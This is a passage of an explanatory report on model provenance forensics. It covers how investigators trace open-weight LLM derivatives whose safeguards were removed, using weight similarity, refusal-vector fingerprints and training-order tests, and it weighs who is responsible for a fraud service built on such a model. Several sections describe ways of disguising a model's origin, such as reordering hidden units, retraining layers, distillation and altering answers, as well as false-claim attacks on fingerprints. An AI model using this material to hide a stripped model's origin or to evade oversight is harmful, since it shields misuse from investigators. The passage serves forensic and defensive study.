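where θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the parent and child, and θ₀ is the set of weights from which the parent's own training began. This applies the child's fine-tuning in reverse to the parent's starting point. For language models, the researchers put 300 prompts to the parent, the child and the evolution model, collected five answers to each, and converted the answers into lists of numbers. A small neural network, trained on known pairs, combines the child's list with the evolution model's. The more closely the result resembles the parent's list, the more likely the claimed relationship is to be real.

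In a Llama 3.1 8B family, the method accepted 97% of related pairs and 2% of unrelated pairs. In a Qwen2.5 1.5B family, it accepted 99% and 1%. The investigator needs the weights of both models, a suitable θ₀ and labelled pairs for training.

The scores also fall with each generation. In one set of image-recognition models, they clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and below 0.20 for unrelated models. A gap like that could distinguish a safety-trained parent from a raw grandparent. For language models, however, Shang and colleagues substituted siblings for grandparents, reasoning that both are two steps away. They report an AUC of 0.977 for rejecting false claims of parentage in the Llama 3 family, but this doesn't show that the method can reject a real grandparent. They also used the raw Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint as θ₀, so it was the reference point rather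 than a possible parent.

The other method doesn't need the weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, measure how probable each model finds the examples used in fine-tuning. Training on a task raises this probability, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. Suppose three related models have the following average log-probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a better fit:

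| Model | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Model 1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Model 2 | −1.3 | −1.1 |

Going from the base to model 2 improves the fit to both tasks, so model 2 is probably two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base. Going from model 1 to model 2 improves only the fit to task B, which suggests that model 1 is the direct parent of model 2. Going from model 2 to model 1 worsens the fit to task B, so the measure isn't symmetric.

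Their main method, TRACE-Edge, applies this reasoning to every pair of models and finds the tree that fits best overall. Across 25 trees, it identified the correct parent for 74% of models when the researchers used the actual training examples. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. But the investigator must know every task used in the family and have access to every intermediate model. The investigator also needs the probabilities that the model gives to a chosen text, which a service that returns only answers doesn't reveal.

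### A raw or a safety-trained parent

An investigator could use the geometry behind Witness Overlap to approach the fraud case, comparing the raw checkpoint, the safety-trained checkpoint and the service's model. Suppose safety training and the later modification made equally large, unrelated changes.

| True parent of the service's model | Cosine measured from the raw checkpoint | Cosine measured from the safety-trained checkpoint |
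|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained checkpoint | 0.71 | 0 |
| Raw checkpoint | 0 | 0.71 |

The lower cosine again marks the parent. But removing safeguards may be related to safety training, because it could partly reverse the same changes. If the modification undid 60% of the safety update and also made an unrelated change as large as that update, the cosines would be 0.37 from the raw checkpoint and 0.51 from the safety-trained one. An investigator using the rule would then wrongly identify the raw checkpoint as the parent and conclude that nobody had removed any safeguards. By this calculation, the rule gives the wrong parent once the modification has undone more than half of the safety update.

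The opposite mistake is also possible. Training the raw checkpoint on conversations like those the developer used might move it more than halfway towards the safety-trained release, which would then look like the parent.

Apparently no published test has been shown to distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues studied some model families based on a raw checkpoint, such as Llama 3 8B, and others based on an instruction-tuned release, such as Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. No family includes both a developer's raw release and its safety-trained release as possible parents. At least one derivative had its restrictions removed, judging by its name. The whole-change version made no errors in that model's family, but it was only tested on whether the derivative came from the instruction-tuned release or the reverse.

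The closest published result comes from Li and colleagues, who tried to tell parent-child pairs from siblings. The service's model is a child of the safety-trained checkpoint if it was built from that checkpoint, and a sibling if it was built from the raw one. With a threshold set on other model families, Li and colleagues classified pairs correctly 82.4% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of pair. An error rate of about one in six is too high to support an accusation, and the rate might be different for models with their safeguards removed.

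The developer may have a record of the order in which the model was trained on its examples, which is better evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on language models' tendency to memorize later examples better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, a correlation between their order and how well another model has memorized each one is evidence that the other model depends on the developer's training run. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

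Those tests used the order of the base models' training data. A developer could try the same test with the order of its safety-training data. That order could not have left a trace in the raw checkpoint or in derivatives made directly from it, so a clear match would point to the safety-trained release. A failure to match would be less conclusive, because safety training uses far fewer examples than pretraining and the later modification might have weakened the trace they left.

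Testing these ideas would take little computing power, since Witness Overlap analysed all 176 language models in about eight hours on one graphics processor. It would be harder to assemble derivatives of both kinds of checkpoint, including some that no longer refuse, with parents confirmed by training records rather than just tags. Until somebody does this, an investigator with only the weights can name the family but should leave open whether anyone removed safeguards. Training scripts or a downloaded copy of the parent on the seized server could settle the question more reliably.

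## What survives when safeguards are removed or the origin is hidden

People who remove a model's safeguards don't always hide where it came from. One derivative in the collection that Li and colleagues studied has a public name that gives its base model and says the derivative is uncensored. A start-up that passes off another company's model as its own, meanwhile, may leave the safeguards in place. The maker of the fraud service's model may have removed its safeguards, hidden its origin, or both. Hiding the origin requires changing the evidence of it, while someone who only wants to remove safeguards has no particular reason to change anything except how the model responds to harmful requests.

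### Removing safeguards and nothing else

The table shows what should happen to each kind of evidence if somebody removes the safeguards but makes no attempt at concealment.

| Evidence | Expected effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declared records | None | The records are separate from the weights |
| File hashes and signatures | They no longer match | Any change to the file has this effect |
| Weights | Similarity falls very slightly | Calculation, and tests on much larger changes |
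| Answers to ordinary prompts | Probably a small change | Tests on ordinary fine-tunes |
| Refusals | Most disappear | This is the purpose of the change |
| Internal response to harmful requests | Part of the pattern remains | A direct test on two models |
| Planted marks | Depends on the mark | Tests on ordinary derivatives |

Architecture records should be especially durable. An altered model normally keeps its base model's layer count and vocabulary, so its configuration file still points to the right family even if the uploader never filled in a base-model tag.

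The weights should also remain very similar, because a change that transforms a model's behaviour can be tiny compared with the weights themselves. Let the squared size of a matrix be the sum of its squared weights. Suppose somebody adds a change Δ to a matrix W, and the squared size of Δ is 1/4,096 of that of W. Suppose also that Δ is unrelated to W, so that the cosine similarity between them is zero. The length of Δ is then 1/64 of the length of W, and the formula for the similarity between a base model and its fine-tune gives

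cos(W, W + Δ) = 1/√(1 + 1/4,096) ≈ 0.9999.

This similarity corresponds to an angle of less than one degree. Changing every matrix in the model in the same proportion gives the same figure, because it depends only on the ratio between the change and the weights. Lowering the similarity to 0.5 would require a change whose squared size is three times that of W, or 12,288 times the squared size of the change in the example.

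This calculation applies to any small change, whatever its purpose. It doesn't show how much the maker of a particular model changed the weights, and long or careless training could move them much further. A similarity of 0.9999 also wouldn't show that anyone had removed safeguards, since a light fine-tune for customer service could produce the same figure. The comparison identifies the model family, but the investigator needs another method to find out what changed.

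Tests that use only a model's answers should mostly still work too. The prompts in the next-token test by Nikolić and colleagues are harmless sentence fragments that a model with safeguards would not normally refuse, so removing the safeguards should have no direct effect on the model's score. There could be side effects, however. Most of the derivatives that LLMPrint missed had become worse at standard benchmarks, and a clumsy removal of safeguards might do similar damage.

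Refusals are a poor basis for comparing models. Suppose a base model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and a derivative without safeguards refuses only two of those 95. The models respond the same way to just seven requests, the two that both refuse and the five that both answer. An investigator relying on this comparison would probably conclude that the models were unrelated, although their weights might be almost identical.

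### A fingerprint based on refusals

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still process them differently from harmless ones. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, used this difference to trace models. They gave each model harmful and harmless prompts and measured the average difference in its internal activations between the two groups. This difference is a list of numbers called a refusal vector. They compared models by the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors, which requires access to the models' weights.

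The full set contained about 5,000 prompts of each kind, but 500 prompts were enough to produce a refusal vector with a similarity above 0.98 to the one from the full set.

Xu and Sheng tested derivatives of seven base models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, two models with their safeguards removed, and eight models trained independently by different developers.

| Models compared | Cosine similarity |
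|---|---|
| Base model and quantized copy | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Base model and version with an adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Base model and fine-tune | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Base model and merge | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| The two models without safeguards | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Independently trained models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

A separate experiment matched each of 76 derivatives from six base families to the family whose refusal vector was closest to its own. All 76 matches were correct, but the set included neither of the two models without safeguards.

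The test made a perfect score easier to achieve. The six families differ in size and architecture, so an investigator could have distinguished many of them by their configuration files alone. Every derivative also came from one of the six candidates. When the true family might be missing, Xu and Sheng propose rejecting any match that scores below 0.2. They report that this threshold works on unrelated models, but they chose it after seeing those models' scores.

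The result for models without safeguards is encouraging and more relevant to the fraud case. Removing safeguards targets the behaviour that a refusal vector measures, yet both models still scored far above any unrelated pair. If part of that trace survives, traces in parts of the model unrelated to refusal should survive at least as well.

But these scores cover only two models, and Xu and Sheng don't state which base model they compared them with. Both models are versions of Llama 3 8B, while the only Llama base models Xu and Sheng list are from the later Llama 3.1 release. If they used Llama 3.1, some of the drop may reflect differences between the two releases rather than the loss of safeguards.

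The margin is also narrower for the compressed fingerprint, which reduces each refusal vector to 512 bits so that a platform can store and compare many of them. The two models then scored 0.26 and 0.29, while the highest-scoring unrelated pair scored 0.13. A platform screening thousands of uploads would need to know how often unrelated pairs score above 0.13, and the study's eight models form only 28 pairs.

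Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Xu and Sheng write that standard derivatives score above 0.80, but two of the fine-tunes and all seven merges in their results scored lower. They also report that, for merges, the correct family led the runner-up by an average of 0.796, which is higher than any merge's similarity score in the other experiment. Their reference list credits REEF and two other fingerprinting methods to the wrong authors. These citation errors are a reason to want another team to repeat the study, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

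### Whether a low score reveals tampering

Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop in similarity could itself be forensic evidence. On this view, a high score indicates an ordinary derivative, a score of about 0.5 indicates a derivative with its safeguards removed, and a score near zero indicates an unrelated model.

Their own results undermine this idea. They compared six derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B with one another, including one its maker had pruned and one DeepSeek had made by distillation. The pruned model's similarity scores with the other five were between 0.29 and 0.34. The distilled model scored between 0.53 and 0.63 with the four unpruned models. These scores compare derivatives with each other, so they aren't directly equivalent to comparisons with a base model. Still, they show that ordinary processing can lower the score at least as much as safeguard removal did.

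A low score might also mean that a model came from the raw checkpoint, which never learned to refuse. This is the distinction the investigator of the fraud service most needs to make, and Xu and Sheng didn't test it.

To find out whether the drop is useful, researchers would need many derivatives of one base model, some with their safeguards removed and others with various ordinary changes. They could then measure how often a given threshold would wrongly flag an ordinary derivative. Even a reliable threshold would add little to what an investigator could learn about a model's refusals by sending it harmful requests. It is harder to determine whether somebody removed the refusals on purpose, and a refusal vector doesn't show intent.

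### Planted marks

A developer can mark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The model learns this behaviour, like refusal, through a relatively small amount of extra training, and later training can weaken either one.

Xu and Sheng compared two such marking schemes with three fingerprints on 48 ordinary derivatives. One scheme succeeded in 52% of cases and the other in 58%. The three fingerprints (their own refusal vectors, HuRef and REEF) each identified the right base model in all 48. Xu and Sheng don't explain how the marks got into the derivatives. They may have marked the base models first and then made the derivatives themselves, since derivatives that others had already published couldn't contain a mark planted later.

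The low success rates fit the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, whose statistical mark survived fine-tuning far better than schemes of this type. A developer that wants to recognise its model after someone removes the safeguards should therefore choose a mark spread across many word choices or weights, and test it on models without safeguards before release.

### How much of the case rests on inference

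The main studies of weights and answers provide little direct evidence about models without safeguards.

Zhu and colleagues discuss derivatives for conversation, programming and mathematics, but they don't describe any of them as having had its safeguards removed. Nikolić and colleagues name the base models in their paper but not the 483 derivatives, so readers can't check how many had lost their safeguards. Cisco reports that its tool recognised every "alignment" derivative in its benchmark, meaning models given the kind of training developers use to teach refusals. It doesn't report a separate result for models that had lost their safeguards.

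Li and colleagues list all their models, including the one described as uncensored. The version of their method that compares the strongest directions of change identified the correct parent in all 160 pairs when it used every available witness, so it also identified that model's parent. They don't say whether the model was among the 14 derivatives that the next-token test missed.

The belief that ancestry remains detectable therefore depends partly on tests of changes much larger than removing safeguards. In the most extreme case, the independence tests still connected Llemma to Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training. Casper and colleagues estimate that removing safeguards costs tens of dollars, which would pay for only a tiny fraction of that training.

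This reasoning is strongest for tests that use the order of a model's hidden units. Removing safeguards gives nobody a reason to reorder the units, and if 750 billion tokens of training didn't disturb the order, a much shorter run is unlikely to. It is weaker for tests that measure something close to refusal, because even a small change can have a large effect when it targets what the test measures. With the refusal vector, for example, the two models without safeguards scored lower than any of the ordinary fine-tunes.

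A straightforward experiment could test directly whether weights still reveal a model's family after its safeguards are removed. Researchers could collect models whose makers openly state that they removed the safeguards, confirm each model's parent from training records, and run the existing tests on both these models and ordinary fine-tunes of the same base models. Until there are more such results, the conclusion that weights do reveal the family is well supported but not thoroughly tested.

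### Disguising the weights

Concealment is a different problem because the person hiding the model's origin may know how the tests work. The easiest method is to falsify the records, but this doesn't change the weights or the model's answers.

The next easiest way to disguise a model is to change its stored weights without changing its answers, for example by reordering hidden units. This takes little computing power because it needs no further training.

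Zhu and colleagues applied a combination of these changes to Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes, then compared the altered models with the original Llama 2. The table shows some of their results and those for two unrelated models. HuRef produces three similarity scores for each pair.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | HuRef scores | First test, weights | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
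| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.99 to 1.00 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 1.5, disguised | Yes | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.69 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 2 7B, disguised | Yes | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.52 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Original Llama 7B | No | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| AmberChat | No | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The disguised models looked unrelated to Llama 2 under HuRef and the first test, even though one of them is Llama 2. The second test detected both models.

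Zhu and colleagues also tried to reverse the disguise by calculating the transformation that would bring the suspect model's weights as close as possible to the known model's. But this calculation could also align two unrelated models, so a match wouldn't show that the models were related.

These disguises can't defeat a test based on the model's answers. In the experiment, the disguised Vicuna's next-token predictions differed from Llama 2's by exactly the same amount as the ordinary Vicuna's did. If the police have seized the fraud service's server, the investigator should run the query tests as well as the weight comparisons. To defeat both, someone would have to change the model's answers, which can make the model worse.

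The second test's success is also limited because Zhu and colleagues knew which disguises they were testing. They acknowledge that nobody can list every change that leaves a model's answers intact, and they tried to get around this problem in their next experiment.

### Retraining layers from scratch

Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a stronger adversary might throw away part of a copied model and train a replacement. To simulate this, they replaced the block of hidden units in one layer of Vicuna 1.5 with a new block with random weights. They then trained the new block to reproduce the old one's outputs and left the rest of the model unchanged. They did this separately for each of Vicuna's 32 layers and used the second test to compare each new block with the corresponding block in Llama 2.

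The test detected a connection in all 32 cases. The weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶, for layer 31, and every other result was below 10⁻¹⁷³. The replacement in layer 31 was also the least accurate copy, with a final training error of 2.3, compared with at most 0.012 for the others.

The new blocks matched the originals despite inheriting no weights, probably because a block can reproduce another's outputs closely only by developing many similar hidden units. Layer 31 fits this explanation, since its new block imitated the original least well and also had the weakest match.

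Zhu and colleagues argue that if some arrangement of the weights gave the same outputs but fooled the test, training from a random start should be about as likely to find it as to find something close to the original. None of the 32 runs found such an arrangement, which suggests to them that the test would withstand many kinds of disguise.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an adversary could search specifically for an arrangement that defeats the test. Such an arrangement might exist even if ordinary training would almost never reach it. Zhu and colleagues describe their simulated adversary as only "somewhat strong".

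They also replaced only one block at a time, so the other 31 blocks were untouched and would have revealed the connection anyway. An adversary who wanted to remove every trace would have to replace far more of the model, and small errors in each new block could add up to a noticeable loss of quality. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would still work after that, or whether the resulting model would be worth using.

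### Pruning, quantization and merging

Some changes can hide a model's origin unintentionally. Pruning is the most drastic because it deletes some of the weights that could be compared with the original's. Zhu and colleagues used their second test to check five pruned models for layers that matched a layer of the larger original.

| Pruned model | Original model | Layers in pruned model | Layers with a match |
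|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 | 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 24 | 23 |
| Minitron 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 16 |

The cut-off for a match varied from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹⁰, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But even the two smallest models, which had lost most of the original's weights, still clearly matched it in most layers. By contrast, pruning reduced the refusal vector's similarity to about 0.3 in the one case Xu and Sheng examined. A test that looks for matching hidden units is therefore better for a model that somebody may have compressed.

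Quantization and merging caused fewer problems for Li and colleagues' method of telling parent from child. When they rounded only the child's weights to 8 bits, the method identified the parent correctly in 794 of 800 decisions with one witness, and in all 65 pairs with every available witness. When they merged pairs of models that shared a base, the method with one witness correctly identified the base as the merged model's ancestor 95.7% to 97.0% of the time. It can't identify the two models that were merged, so someone could use merging to hide the most recent steps in a model's history, though the model's family would still be recognisable.

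None of these experiments involved people trying to defeat the method. Li and colleagues state that they did not validate it against deliberate tampering.

### Disguising the answers

If the fraud service's model is available only through a website, its operator controls everything the investigator sees. The operator can change the answers without changing the model's weights, for example by adding hidden instructions. This takes little effort and can happen by accident. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the chat formats that publishers recommend were alone enough to make the next-token test little better than guessing.

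Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion out of scope. They assume that the derivative's maker doesn't know which prompts, control models or settings the tester will use, and they acknowledge that a maker who knew could alter the derivative's answers to make it look less like the base model. Their recall of 80% to 90% therefore applies to derivatives whose makers weren't trying to avoid the test, and it could be much lower if a maker were determined to do so.

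The test's 5% error rate doesn't cover evasion. Nikolić and colleagues point out that no formula limits the errors that arise when a derivative stops resembling its parent. Researchers can only measure those errors by experiment, and for evasion they would need real or simulated operators who were trying to evade the test.

The investigator can still use new prompts for each next-token test, so an operator can't prepare by changing the answers to a known list of questions, as might be possible with Stemma's public ones. The operator would have to change the model's ordinary word choices across a wide range of subjects, or recognise test prompts as they arrived. Broad changes could make the service's writing worse, but Nikolić and colleagues didn't measure how much quality an operator would have to give up.

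An operator who disguises a model's answers makes a missed match more likely, but this gives no reason to expect a false match with a particular base model unless the operator deliberately imitates it. A clear match with suitable controls is therefore still useful evidence of a model's origin when the operator is uncooperative. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that the model has a different origin.

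### Distillation

Training a student model from random weights on another model's answers is the most complete way to break the connection between their weights, so a comparison of the weights should find nothing. Cisco's tool made four errors, and Cisco describes the changes behind them, including distillation into a much smaller network, as fundamental limits of comparing pairs of weights.

The layer-retraining experiment doesn't contradict this, because each new block had to reproduce the internal outputs of one particular block, with the rest of the network already in place. A student model that learns only from finished text has to match the teacher's answers but can use quite different internal steps to produce them.

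Cost is the main obstacle to using distillation to hide a model's origin. A student model that starts from random weights needs training on the scale of pretraining to become as capable as a leading model. Nikolić and colleagues similarly argue that as modifications to a model become more extensive, their cost approaches that of training a new one. Someone who copied a model to save money would lose most of the saving.

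Distillation is much cheaper if the student starts as an existing open-weight model, but the student then carries that model's weights. DeepSeek, for example, trained a Llama model on answers from a larger model of its own. In Xu and Sheng's tests, the resulting model therefore had a similarity above 0.5 with most of the other Llama derivatives, although they write that distillation transfers knowledge without preserving the original parameters. A weight comparison would reveal the Llama ancestry but not DeepSeek's larger model, which supplied much of the student's behaviour.

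If the fraud service's model is a student of this kind, the investigator could correctly identify whose weights it contains and still not know where it learned to write fraudulent messages. Within the model itself, only its answers could connect it to the teacher, and similar answers are weak evidence. Stronger evidence would have to come from outside the model, such as stored copies of the teacher's answers, training scripts or records of many queries to the teacher.

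## From a technical match to responsibility

Suppose the investigator has established that the fraud service's model descends from a well-known open-weight model. The match alone doesn't show who is to blame for the harm to the victims. Blame also depends on what particular people did, what duties they had and whether the harm would have happened anyway.

### What an accusation has to establish

An argument from the match to somebody's responsibility needs five premises:

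1. The service's model descends from B.
2. B had safeguards.
3. An identifiable person or company removed them.
4. That party, B's developer or the platform that hosted the model had a duty to prevent the misuse and failed in it.
5. The harm depended on the removal.

Provenance tests directly support only the claim that one model is derived from another. The evidence can be very strong if investigators have the weights, and is weaker if they can only send prompts.

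Checking that B had safeguards requires knowing which release B is. Developers usually say which of their releases received safety training, but a test often identifies only a model family, and the service's maker may have started from the family's raw checkpoint. Studies of "uncensored" models can group raw checkpoints with models whose safeguards were removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, counting any model that lacks proper safeguards. One of them, with over 19 million downloads, is a well-known developer's raw release, which had no safeguards to remove.

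Testing a model's weights or answers does not reveal who removed its safeguards. Whether anyone had a duty depends on the law, the licence and the platform's rules.

Provenance does help show whether the harm depended on removing the safeguards, because an investigator who knows the base model can send it the same requests that the service's customers made. If the base model refuses them, the removal mattered, but if it writes the messages too, the removal may have made little difference. This is a real possibility with fraud, because a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks harmless when nothing in it shows that the invoice is fake.

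The operator might also have used a different model if B's safeguards had stayed in place. That possibility hardly excuses the person who removed them, but it weakens the claim that B's release made the fraud possible.

Doubts about the separate premises add up. Suppose a weight comparison makes descent 99.9% certain, and each of the other four premises is 90% likely if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five hold is

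0.999 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

A better provenance test could hardly improve this figure. The investigator would learn more from the server's login records.

### The case for and against blaming the original developer

The best argument for holding B's developer responsible is that it could foresee the misuse. Anyone who releases weights today knows that others can remove the safeguards cheaply and that some will. The developer is also best able to act. It can test what the model does without its safeguards, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to release the weights, but it can't take the model back after release. The person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or live abroad, so if the developer isn't responsible, the victims may have nobody to pursue.

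A draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, reflected part of this view. It would have let developers claim a "limited duty exemption" for some models. To qualify, a developer had to be able to provide reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability, even allowing for later modifications. According to a California Assembly analysis, these modifications included removing safeguards against hazardous misuse.

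On the other side, the developer added the safeguards, and a stranger deliberately removed them. No known method of safety training would have stopped a determined person with the weights. If developers had to answer for everything people did with altered copies, many would probably stop releasing weights, which would hurt the much larger number of people who use them harmlessly. The developer may also have had no way to leave out the ability that was misused, since a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one.

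The strength of each argument depends on the harm. The case against holding the developer responsible is strong for fraud, because it takes a general ability that many other models have. The case is much weaker for a rare and dangerous ability, such as building working cyber exploits, that the developer could have found by testing the model without safeguards before release. A match shows only that the developer's model was involved, so a fair judgment would also look at what the developer knew and could have done at the time.

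### The people who strip models and the people who copy them

Finding the base model also does little to identify the person who modified it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs studied how models without safeguards spread between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale keywords and went through the uploads of 15 prolific publishers, then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidate repositories.

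| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets for malicious training | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

Each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, most of them quantized to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of these published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published copies.

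Suppose the investigator finds the exact file that the fraud service runs. Copies outnumber originals by more than two to one, so the file probably came from an account that had repackaged somebody else's work. That account's owner may not have chosen the model for its missing safeguards. Models with their safeguards removed made up 80% of the largest redistributor's output, but only 6% of the output of another of the top three, which converts all sorts of models in bulk.

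Tracing the file to B also doesn't show which stripped version it came from, because many people may have removed B's safeguards independently, and all their models would match B. The investigator would need to subtract B's weights from the service's model and from each known stripped version, then compare the differences. Even a clear result would lead only to an account name. 10a Labs did not try to find out who was behind any account.

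Knowing the base model also doesn't reveal where all the copies are. A search for identical files would miss quantized copies. Copies also spread beyond the platform where they first appeared. Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on five other hosting platforms, and some copies will be on private computers that nobody can search.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce its availability, and that action against a few redistributors would have a larger effect. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the study counted repositories rather than downloads, and other accounts could take over the redistribution. One of the three large redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, after the researchers collected their data. They write that its copies persist elsewhere but don't report how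 many they found.

The counts are uncertain because GPT-5 classified each repository once, nobody checked the results by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure precision or recall. By comparison, Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models their method had flagged, and all 84 lacked safeguards. If the sample was representative, probably no more than about 4% of the flagged models are mistakes, but the test did not measure how many models without safeguards the method missed.

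The origin of 777 entries (6.3%) remained unresolved. Most were copies of models with invented names and no information about the base. That share is low given that fewer than 30% of all models on Hugging Face specify a parent, and it suggests that most people who openly publish stripped models also reveal which family they used. But a search for telltale words mainly finds people who advertise what they did. A model like the fraud service's, with a new name and no description, would probably not be in the dataset.

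### False matches in a large scan

A platform could look for undeclared derivatives by testing every model it hosts, but even a very accurate test produces many false matches when most of those models are unrelated to the base model.

Li and colleagues provide usable error rates for the next-token test, which found 91.25% of related pairs and made one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Suppose a platform scans a million models for derivatives of B, and 5,000 of them really are derivatives. The expected results are

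5,000 × 0.9125 ≈ 4,560 correct matches and

995,000 × 1/2,400 ≈ 415 false matches.

About 92% of the matches would be correct. The platform would wrongly flag 415 models and miss about 440 real derivatives.

However, the estimated false-match rate is based on a single error, and a second would have doubled it. For one error in 2,400, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 1 in 95,000 to 1 in 430. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters and what happens if real derivatives are rarer.

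| Real derivatives in a million models | False-match rate | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 4,560 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 4,560 | 415 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 430 | 4,560 | 2,300 | 66% |
| 500 | 1 in 2,400 | 456 | 416 | 52% |
| 50 | 1 in 2,400 | 46 | 417 | 10% |

The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 2,400 pairs involve only 160 derivatives and so aren't 2,400 independent trials. Searching for several base models at once would also multiply the false matches. With ten base models and the same error rate, the platform should expect about 4,150 of them, almost as many as the correct matches in the original example.

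The same arithmetic explains why a match means more in a targeted investigation. The odds that a model is a derivative after a match are

odds after = odds before × (recall / false-match rate).

With these error rates, the factor in brackets is 0.9125 × 2,400 = 2,190. In the scan, the odds before the test are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199, so a match raises them to about 11 to 1. If the police had found a downloaded copy of B on the operator's laptop, the odds might be even before the test, and a match would raise them to 2,190 to 1, or to about 390 to 1 with the highest false-match rate in the table.

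A platform can reduce the problem because it holds the weights of every model it hosts. It could use a test that needs little compute to choose about 5,000 models, then run a strict weight comparison on each. A second test helps most if it relies on different evidence. If specialised medical vocabulary causes errors in both tests, for example, they would tend to wrongly flag the same models.

### False claims and honest mistakes

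These error rates also hold only if the person running the test is honest. A developer might falsely claim that another company's model is a copy of its own to collect licence fees or damage a competitor.

*FIT-Print* (2025) calls this a false claim attack. In many ownership tests, the developer registers a set of inputs as its model's fingerprint and later shows that a suspect model responds to them as its own does. A dishonest developer can choose inputs to which many independently trained models will respond in the same way. It registers them, waits for a competitor to release a model, and then presents the match as evidence of copying. *FIT-Print* tested this attack against three existing methods. After the attack, independent models appeared about as close to the claimant's model as real copies did, or closer. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examined the same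 threat for earlier ownership tests.

Registering a fingerprint before the disputed model appears is therefore not enough to prevent fraud. The fingerprint also must not match models known to be unrelated, and someone other than the claimant should choose those models.

Other parties could mislead an investigator too. An uploader could falsely name a company's model as the base, perhaps to attract downloads. Someone who wanted to implicate B's developer could train an unrelated model to imitate B's answers. Imitating B's weights would be harder, but someone with a copy of B could plant it on a server that had never run it. A test would then correctly match the file to B, but the investigator would be wrong to conclude that the service had used it.

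Honest mistakes are probably more common. The investigator might test the wrong model from a seized server that holds several, choose unsuitable control models, or mistake a sibling for the parent.

### What a platform and a court should require

The evidence required should depend on what happens if the match is wrong. Chang and colleagues suggest that similarity could trigger further inquiry but shouldn't automatically establish that a model has a prohibited ancestor. They regard fingerprints as useful for finding inconsistencies in declared records and deciding which models to examine more closely.

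If a test that needs little compute finds a match, the platform has good reason to compare the weights and ask the uploader for an explanation. If the weights closely match a banned model's, the platform can reasonably take the upload down, provided the uploader can appeal, because it can restore the model later. The platform should also check how the upload behaves, because modifications may have corrected a banned model's fault or removed an acceptable model's safeguards.

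A court that might punish someone or award damages should ask for more:

- The police should record the hash of the seized file immediately, and show that the service was running that file at the time of the harm.
- The reference copy of B should come from its developer, with a valid signature if there is one.
- An independent expert should choose the prompts, control models and cut-off before seeing any results.
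- The expert should report error rates for close relatives, including siblings and other versions of B, because unrelated models are too easy to tell apart.
- The defence should be able to repeat the test on the same files.
- The accuser should offer separate evidence of who changed the model, what duty they had and how the change contributed to the harm.

This last kind of evidence will often be more ordinary than the provenance test. A training script with the defendant's name on it or a message offering to sell the altered model could prove more than any comparison of weights.

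### Whom the law reaches

Ordinary criminal law already covers the operator of the fraud service, because fraud is a crime whatever the tool. Responsibility is harder to determine for people earlier in the model's supply chain.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, but the European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its suggested indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the computing power used for the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model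 with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Safeguard removal may take only an afternoon and cost tens of dollars, which puts it far below this threshold, so the indicator would miss it. The indicator would pick out the further training that turned Llama 2 into the mathematics model Llemma, which exceeded the threshold by using 37.5% of the original budget.

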